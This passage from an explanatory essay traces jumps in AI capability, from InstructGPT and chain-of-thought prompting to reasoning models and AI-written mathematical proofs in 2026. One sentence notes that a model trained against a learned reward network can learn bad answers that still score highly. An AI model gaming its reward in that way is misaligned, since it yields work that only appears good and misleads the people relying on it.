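Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current model and the first-stage model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, for example, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 1.5 points. Training therefore favors a change in the model's answers only if the gain in score exceeds the penalty.

Contractors then compared the result, InstructGPT, with GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. This fell to 71 per cent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of following instructions, so a skilled user could already get part of the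 benefit through prompting. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The smaller model had about 1/135 as many parameters. If that counts as a 135-fold reduction in compute, it equals nearly five years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, with the compute needed halving every eight months. But their estimate is based on how well models predict text, and there is no earlier trend for how much people like the answers.

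The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, which might have favoured InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues found similar preferences in a second group who had supplied none. A more serious limitation is that people can prefer a model that is no more capable. The tuning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third stage only partly reversed these declines.

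InstructGPT did make things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it did so 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But it still tended to accept false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories.

Researchers had trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human preferences in 2017, and later used the same method to improve summaries. OpenAI's contribution in 2022 was to apply it to the wide range of requests that customers send to a large language model.

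### Step-by-step prompting

GPT-3 had popularised few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model imitates them without further training. This worked badly on problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that it worked much better if the examples included the working as well as the answers.

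In one problem from "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022), a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only the answer, the model replied 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The model can use each intermediate result it has written to work out the next step, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem at once.

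The main experiment used GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. The researchers wrote eight examples and tested models of different sizes from Google and OpenAI.

| Model | Parameters | Solved with answers-only examples | Solved with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
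| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | presumably 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | not stated | 19.7% | 63.1% |

Small models did slightly worse with the worked examples, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. The largest PaLM model solved more than three times as many problems with them as with ordinary prompting. The gain over the previous record was much smaller. A version of GPT-3 trained for these problems, with a second model to check its answers, had already solved 55 per cent. PaLM beat it by only two percentage points and Codex by eight, but neither needed special training for the task. An estimate of how many years of progress this gain represented would therefore depend heavily on whether it was measured from the record or from ordinary prompting.

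Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations on the larger LaMDA model. To test whether it benefited merely from producing more text before answering, they had it write a row of dots first. It solved 6.4 per cent of the problems, about the same as without the working. It solved 6.1 per cent when it gave the working after the answer, and 5.4 per cent when it wrote only an equation before the answer. The model therefore seems to have used the content of the steps. In 48 of the 50 correct answers they checked, the steps were also correct.

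A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the benefit without any examples. They added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, then prompted the model again to extract its final answer. This raised text-davinci-002's score from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems.

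The gain on StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, was less reliable. The step-by-step sentence appeared to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent, but the lower figure depended on the wording used to request the final answer. With the plainer wording "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 per cent without the sentence and 52.3 per cent with it. The arithmetic results hardly changed when Kojima and colleagues made the same substitution, so they are much better evidence that the sentence helps.

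Step-by-step prompting, which did not change the models themselves, showed that they could already do more than the usual tests had measured. Developers later trained models to work through problems in this way, which led to the reasoning models of 2024.

### Diffusion models for images

The image generators of 2022 depended on a different method, diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then make a new picture from pure noise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015, borrowing from the physics of how particles spread, and Jonathan Ho and colleagues developed the most widely used version in 2020.

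During training, a program mixes a real image with random noise. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) gives the formula, in which x is the original image, ε is the noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the damage increases:

noisy image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, a is 0.64 and the noise for that pixel is −0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or 0.34. A neural network receives the noisy image and the level of damage, and predicts the noise. If it correctly predicts −0.5, the program can rearrange the formula to recover the original 0.8. If it predicts −0.4, the estimate is about 0.73. Training reduces the difference between the predicted noise and the real noise over many images and levels of damage. According to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), this simple target gave better images than Sohl-Dickstein's original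 one.

To generate an image, the program starts with random values and uses the network to estimate the noise in them. It removes a little of that noise and repeats the process, often many times. The early steps can set only the rough layout because the values are still almost all noise. Later steps add the details.

Each step runs the whole network, which takes a lot of computation when the image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) reduced the computation by first training an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstruct it. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only in this compressed version, and the second network of the pair then turns the result into pixels. Stable Diffusion is a variant of this design, according to *BGDB* (2024). For a colour image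 of 512 by 512 pixels, it works on a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each point, which makes 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, or 48 times fewer.

The user's text guides the image through attention. The queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text, so each part of the image can use the words relevant to it.

In the 2021 experiments, latent diffusion set new records for filling in missing parts of images and for generating images of a given category. Its results were highly competitive but not the best at generating images from text, the task that made it famous. Its greater advantage was that it needed much less computing than diffusion on pixels. More people could afford to train and run such models, which probably contributed as much to the models' spread as any improvement in the images.

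### ChatGPT and its users

ChatGPT did not use diffusion, and users could try step-by-step prompting themselves. OpenAI (2022) says it trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. The contractors also ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot.

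ChatGPT's underlying language model belonged to a series called GPT-3.5. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had not previously announced this series, which it had trained on text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021. GPT-3.5 was newer than the GPT-3 of 2020, but customers had already been using it before they knew the name. Kojima and colleagues tested one model in the series, text-davinci-002, through OpenAI's paid service in April and May 2022. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Liam Fedus of OpenAI says that ChatGPT and the InstructGPT then on sale came from the same language model, and that his team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

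The public response was far larger than this description suggests. *ChatGPT (Nov 2022)*, an anonymous web page, reports 100 million users by January 2023. It gives no source and gets some details of the models wrong, so the figure is only a rough guide. Even 10 million users in two months would have been a sudden change in adoption.

Measured ability had changed earlier and by much less. By the time ChatGPT came out, the GPT-3.5 models already on sale could solve 47 or 63 per cent of the GSM8K problems, depending on the model, with the right prompt. OpenAI illustrated the chatbot's progress with a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT did not correct the mistake, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506. That was a useful improvement, but one chosen example can't show how often it helped. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes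 gave plausible but wrong answers and might fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another.

During most of the InstructGPT project, customers had to join a waiting list, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a web page. Users could also correct it or ask a follow-up question, so they no longer had to get the prompt right the first time. Chat had made up only 8.4 per cent of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type.

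Of the four kinds of jump, ChatGPT best fits a jump in public attention, and it may also be a case of steady improvement crossing a threshold of usefulness. These are hard to tell apart because OpenAI had not released the 2020 model as a free public chatbot. If it had, many people might have tried it and given up when it responded to a request by writing more requests. *Emergence* (2025) reports that ChatGPT surprised even AI researchers, some of whom had thought its abilities were a decade away. Their surprise shows that few of them had followed what the models already on sale could do, but not how fast those models had improved.

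### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were meanwhile arguing about whether language models acquire abilities abruptly as they grow. Scaling laws describe a smooth fall in loss, but they don't predict when a model will be able to add two numbers. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As models grow, their scores on a task that needs such an ability stay near the level of guessing and then rise well above it.

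The 2022 paper "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appeared in larger models but not in smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Only the full model, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded with numbers of four or five digits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

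GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, later passed the test with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so no new method was needed.

Such results show changes with model size, not over time. The tested sizes are far apart, so an ability may develop gradually between one and the next, as may be true of GPT-3's gain on arithmetic word problems.

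Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates the apparent jumps. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, each with the same chance of success. If the test gives credit only when every step is correct, the expected score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of ten correct steps |
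|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 adds about 2 points to the score, while the same rise from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24. Someone who sees only the right-hand column may think the ability suddenly appeared. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit for addition, the larger models got steadily more digits right, according to Quanta Magazine (2024).

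A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden score rises evenly with the logarithm of a model's size, but the test result shows only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, although the hidden score keeps rising evenly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They checked six of their tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they also pointed out that sudden gains occur on multiple-choice tests, where small errors can't accumulate over a long answer. Schaeffer overstated the evidence in public when he told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that his paper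 accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

For a user, the strict score may still be the right one. A sum with one wrong digit in ten is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Gradual progress in each step can therefore produce a fairly sudden change in what a model is useful for. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks abrupt under a yes-or-no score but continuous under a finer one. The answer depends on the purpose, because the finer score is better for predicting how the next model will perform, while the strict one is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

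### Tests of both claims

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) supports Schaeffer's explanation. It tested 19 models on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Average scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 training operations and then rose sharply. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the best models' accuracy at every intermediate step but failed at the last step, which in one part of the test was simple division. Division is hardly a new ability for such models, so the likelier cause is accumulated errors from earlier steps. However, the models came from different developers, so scale was not the only difference between them.

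*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a different result on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. It tested models at many points during training and measured, besides the usual score, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. Both measures change continuously, but they too began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level, which all-or-nothing scoring can't explain. The improvement after that point may still be gradual rather than a leap.

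*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites such findings as a reason to judge each task separately. The survey also describes two models that predicted text equally well but performed very differently on a task when the data differed from their training data, so loss does not fully predict performance either.

Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set their starting values and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. By picking particular seeds, the researchers could produce a chart with either a smooth rise or a sudden jump.

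Suppose, for example, that successful models score 90 and the others 10. If the share of successes rises from 20 to 80 per cent as the models grow, the average score rises from 26 to 74. Someone who trains only one model of each size may see a leap from 10 to 90. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to train the same one many times, so they can't easily tell whether a leap reflects a sudden change or a gradual rise in the share of successes. But the experiment used small models and an artificial task, and nobody knows how often large models split into high and low scorers like this.

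Other researchers have looked for abrupt changes inside a model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports some in continuous internal measurements, and the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites several studies that found sharp transitions during single training runs. The review concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. These transitions are good evidence that training can reorganise a network suddenly. They are weaker evidence for the 2022 claim, which compared finished models of different sizes, because two such models may each have gone through the same change at different points in training.

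## Reasoning models and machine mathematics, 2024 to 2026

Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem at length before answering, so it writes out its working without the step-by-step prompts used in 2022. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a similar model, R1, in January 2025. By November 2026, AI companies were claiming proofs of some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

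### Rewards from answers that a program can check

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI gave few details, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training method much more fully.

DeepSeek started with a language model that had learned only to predict text. The model received problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer. A program then compared the answer with the known solution, or ran the code, and rewarded correct results. InstructGPT's reward had come from a network that imitated contractors' judgement, so a model could learn to write bad answers that the network scored highly. A rule that checks whether the answer is 204 is much harder to exploit,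 although it also rewards a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

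Suppose one of four attempts is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that can sometimes solve some of the problems, which may be why it succeeded only after years of work on larger language models.

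DeepSeek called the first result R1-Zero. It had seen no human examples of reasoning during this training, yet its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the American Olympiad, rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. But its working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

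| Stage | Training | Examples or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation of worked examples | A few thousand, in a readable, conversational style |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | Rules for correctness, format and keeping to one language |
| 3 | Imitation of the model's own best answers, plus other material | About 800,000 examples, including tasks that need no reasoning |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request | Networks that predict human preferences, as well as rules |

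Like resolution and clause learning, the method had precedents. On the day o1 was released, Jason Rute remarked in a theorem-proving forum discussion, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), that its approach closely resembled what already worked for formal proofs. Programs in that field also used more compute on each problem and improved through reinforcement learning. o1 was new in applying these techniques to a general language model.

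### The first scores

*OpenAI o1 & Test-Time Compute*, a web page, gives scores for o1 and for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | about 13% | about 83% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | about 57% | about 78% |

The AIME scores are for the most common answer among 64 attempts. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74 per cent, so most of its lead doesn't depend on repeated attempts. But each attempt was much longer than one of GPT-4o's, and a user might pay for tens of thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning per answer. Part of the gain therefore came from using more computation.

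OpenAI also put o1 in the 89th percentile of competitors on programming problems from the website Codeforces. These were the company's own tests, in subjects where a program can check the answers, which is where reinforcement learning of this kind should help most. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* independently tested o1 on everyday puzzles and found it surprisingly hard to invent ones that o1 couldn't solve. For example, o1 correctly valued 100 pennies above three quarters, unlike other models tested.

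### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new models get nearly everything right on easy ones. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which together predict the model's score:

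score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score 17 per cent, and o1, with 2.28, should score 75 per cent. Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They did not use dates in the calculation, so the method does not force the results onto a smooth trend.

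| Model | Release | Capability | Approximate yearly rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 0.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 0.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 0.4 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and o1 a score of 142.3 on the public index, which uses larger numbers. About 4 points of that rise came in the 15 months to June 2024 and about 13 in the next six months. At the earlier rate, 13 points would have taken about four years, so o1 was about three and a half years ahead of the trend.

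That is a generous estimate. Using the capabilities in the table instead gives a lead of a little over two years. Ho and colleagues also fitted a line to the leading models up to April 2024, including those before GPT-4, and found a gain of 0.352 a year. Measured against that line, o1 was less than a year ahead. Progress was unusually slow in the fifteen months after GPT-4, so a trend that starts there makes later gains look more abrupt.

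The increase in the rate of progress is more impressive than the first gain. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167 on the index, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. The average gain since o1 has been about 14 points a year. If progress had returned to its 2023–24 pace after o1, the score would have been about 148. In the fitted line, the rate after April 2024 is 0.689 a year, almost twice the earlier rate.

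Reasoning models set every new record on this scale between October 2024 and the end of the study, which makes them the obvious explanation for the acceleration. But the estimated turning point comes five months before OpenAI released o1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, set a record in between. The date is only an estimate, and the method is unreliable. When Ho and colleagues tested it on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

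The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where the new training helps most. The index isn't adjusted for the cost of an answer, so gains from longer working count as greater ability. Extending the trend in a straight line from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Progress probably did accelerate, but this evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of the new training from the effects of heavier spending and a recovery after a slow year.

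### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, released in March 2026, in which a player must work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the puzzle, carries out its moves and manages its record of what has happened so far.

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The best score had been 0.5 per cent in March and 30.2 per cent in late July, a rise of about 7 points a month. Astra was three months ahead of that trend with the standard harness and eight months ahead with the other.

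The standard score is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same help. The higher score is more informative about what Astra can do when suitably equipped. A chart that switched from one harness to the other in September would show a 37-point jump in one day for the same model.

### AlphaProof, Lean and the Olympiad

An AIME answer is a whole number, but most mathematics consists of proofs. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check them too. Its kernel, a small part of the software, verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A program can then reward a correct proof just as DeepSeek's rewarded a correct number.

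In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model suggested proof steps in the formal language Lean, a search explored the more promising ones, and the system trained on the proofs that succeeded. Resolution provers had also searched for proofs without human help, but they used fixed strategies, while AlphaProof learned which steps tended to work. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, a score that would have earned a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them.

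A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score with language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English. Both solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's model offered no answer to the sixth. In an interview with Scientific American, members of its team described the lack of an answer as progress in reducing made-up answers.

Formal proving changed in the same direction. In a July post on a Lean forum, Asher (2025) explained that research groups had once generated large amounts of Lean data and trained search programs on it, much as others had done for Go. They were now teaching general language models to write Lean proofs, with Lean checking each step.

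Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, then rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them, the early score would equal only about 9 per cent of the sound problems, so the corrections explain very little of the rise. With a score this high on only 43 problems, the test had almost no room left to measure further progress.

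### From benchmark problems to open ones

Success on open problems came after an embarrassing false start. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. The website that listed the problems labeled them "open" because its owner didn't know of a solution.

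In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems require complete arguments in specialised fields, and that proofs are hard to check without an expert. In May, the company announced a disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Independent mathematicians checked the disproof. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, a later study found that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, could reproduce the result on its own in eight attempts.

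In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results. The company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success.

On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI didn't publish the problems the model failed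 to solve, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the whole set was as hard as the famous problems in the collection, which would make that rate remarkable.

OpenAI's claimed results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted did not endorse the results.

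### Checking the proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). These 17 manuscripts are a small share of the total, but the count includes only problems found in the first few days.

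About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but worried that some of the other proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The manuscripts are slow to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

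Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone still has to confirm that this is the intended statement. For example, a theorem about "every number that is both odd and even" is easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and a related problem arose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper did not contain the same proof. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI used their ideas, which the company denies.

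On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This 1999 conjecture holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three statements in each clause, grows exponentially with the number of variables. If it is false, some method beats every fixed exponential rate, even 1.001ⁿ for n variables, once n is large enough. But Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables, so developers of SAT solvers have no use for it.

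Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the computer scientists who had proposed the hypothesis, joined a group to examine OpenAI's result. They stressed that taking part did not mean certifying it, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. OpenAI released that proof in full but withheld a 1,147-page argument about Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework for particle physics, while five physicists reviewed it.

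The most thorough check so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and one of the two who had accused OpenAI over Navier–Stokes, announced a proof on 20 November. He had worked with the company's model Claude and released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later. They ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. This deals with the two main worries, a misstated theorem and a bug in the kernel.

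Nobody yet understands the whole argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge adapted a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and Claude worked out a crucial part of the adaptation. Alpöge conceded that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense". A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Woody Bledsoe's old objection to unreadable machine proofs applies far more strongly here than to EQP's fifteen-line proof of the Robbins conjecture.

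Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independent machine checkers, but found no record of a full review by mathematicians. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Aaronson wrote that Lean proofs like these give more certainty than journals normally require. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now assumes any proof directly from either company is correct unless he learns otherwise. The October withdrawals are a reason to be more cautious about results without a Lean proof of the full claim.

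### A jump in the matrix multiplication record

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ operations by the usual method. In 1969, Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81. By 2024, the best proven exponent was about 2.371, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). The October manuscripts lowered it to 2.25.

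At the average rate since 1969, that improvement would have taken about 15 years. It took two, so it was 13 years ahead of the trend and passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the exponent had reached about 2.3755 in 1990 and hardly changed afterwards, so the new result is more than 900 years ahead of the trend since 1990.

On 24 November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better than 2.25. If the proof is correct, the record can never be improved. The Lean version covers only calculations without division, a narrower claim than the paper's, and nobody had announced an independent review when the Russian report appeared. The result provides no practical algorithm, so it won't make computers faster.

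By the same measure, AlexNet was three to six years ahead. The two figures measure different things, because the exponent tracks what is known about one mathematical problem, and a person who found the same proof would have changed it by the same amount. The result is also a selected case from about 4,000 attempts. Outsiders cannot tell whether a new method produced it, because OpenAI has published neither the model's name nor the prompts. The model may combine several new ideas or be a larger version of o1.

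## Why new methods produce jumps, and how often

The table compares the seven cases. Where there is an earlier trend, the size of the gain is in years of progress.

| Case | First appearance | Visible gain | Size | What had to come first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 1965 | From very simple formulas to student exercises in algebra | No earlier trend; 10^50 times fewer instances on selected problems | Herbrand's theorem, Prawitz's way of choosing terms | Slow progress and the Lighthill report |
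| Clause learning | Mid-1990s | All 149 circuit-fault problems solved, against 64 for the best rival | No earlier trend; over 7,500 times as fast on these problems | The 1962 search procedure | Chaff in 2001, then steady refinement |
| Expert systems | 1960s | R1 handled orders that had defeated conventional programs | No earlier trend | Production rules, a narrow task, willing specialists | A boom from about 1982, a decline from 1987 |
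| Image recognition | Late 1980s | Error fell from 25.8% to 16.4% in 2012 | 3 to 6 years | Backpropagation, ImageNet, graphics processors | Error fell by at least 29% in each of the next three contests |
| The transformer | 2017 | BLEU score rose from 26.3 to 28.4 | 2 to 6 years, depending on scale | Attention, graphics processors | Much larger language models |
| Generative AI of 2022 | 2015 (diffusion), 2017 (training on preferences) | People preferred a small tuned model to one 135 times its size | Nearly 5 years, if the smaller size counts as saved compute | GPT-3 | ChatGPT and mass adoption |
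| Reasoning models | 2024 | AIME score rose from about 13% to 83% | Under 1 to about 3.5 years | Language models that could already solve some of the problems | Faster progress and machine proofs of open problems |

Expert systems differ most from the other cases because the jump was mainly in adoption, which came years after DENDRAL and MYCIN had introduced the method. Generative AI in 2022 is the most similar case, since customers could already buy models much like the one in ChatGPT. But those models kept improving after the public noticed them, while each new expert system still had to start with new interviews with experts. Clause learning, in contrast, brought a large gain in ability that few people outside the field noticed.

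The cases also differ in how fast progress was after the first gain. Theorem provers improved slowly after resolution, but image recognition improved faster after AlexNet than before it, and language models improved faster after o1. In those two cases, the faster rate of improvement was more important than the first gain.

### A new method overtakes from below

A record includes only the best result so far, so it hides any method that is still behind. Suppose two methods have these error rates in a yearly contest:

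| Year | Old method | New method | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 60% | 26% |
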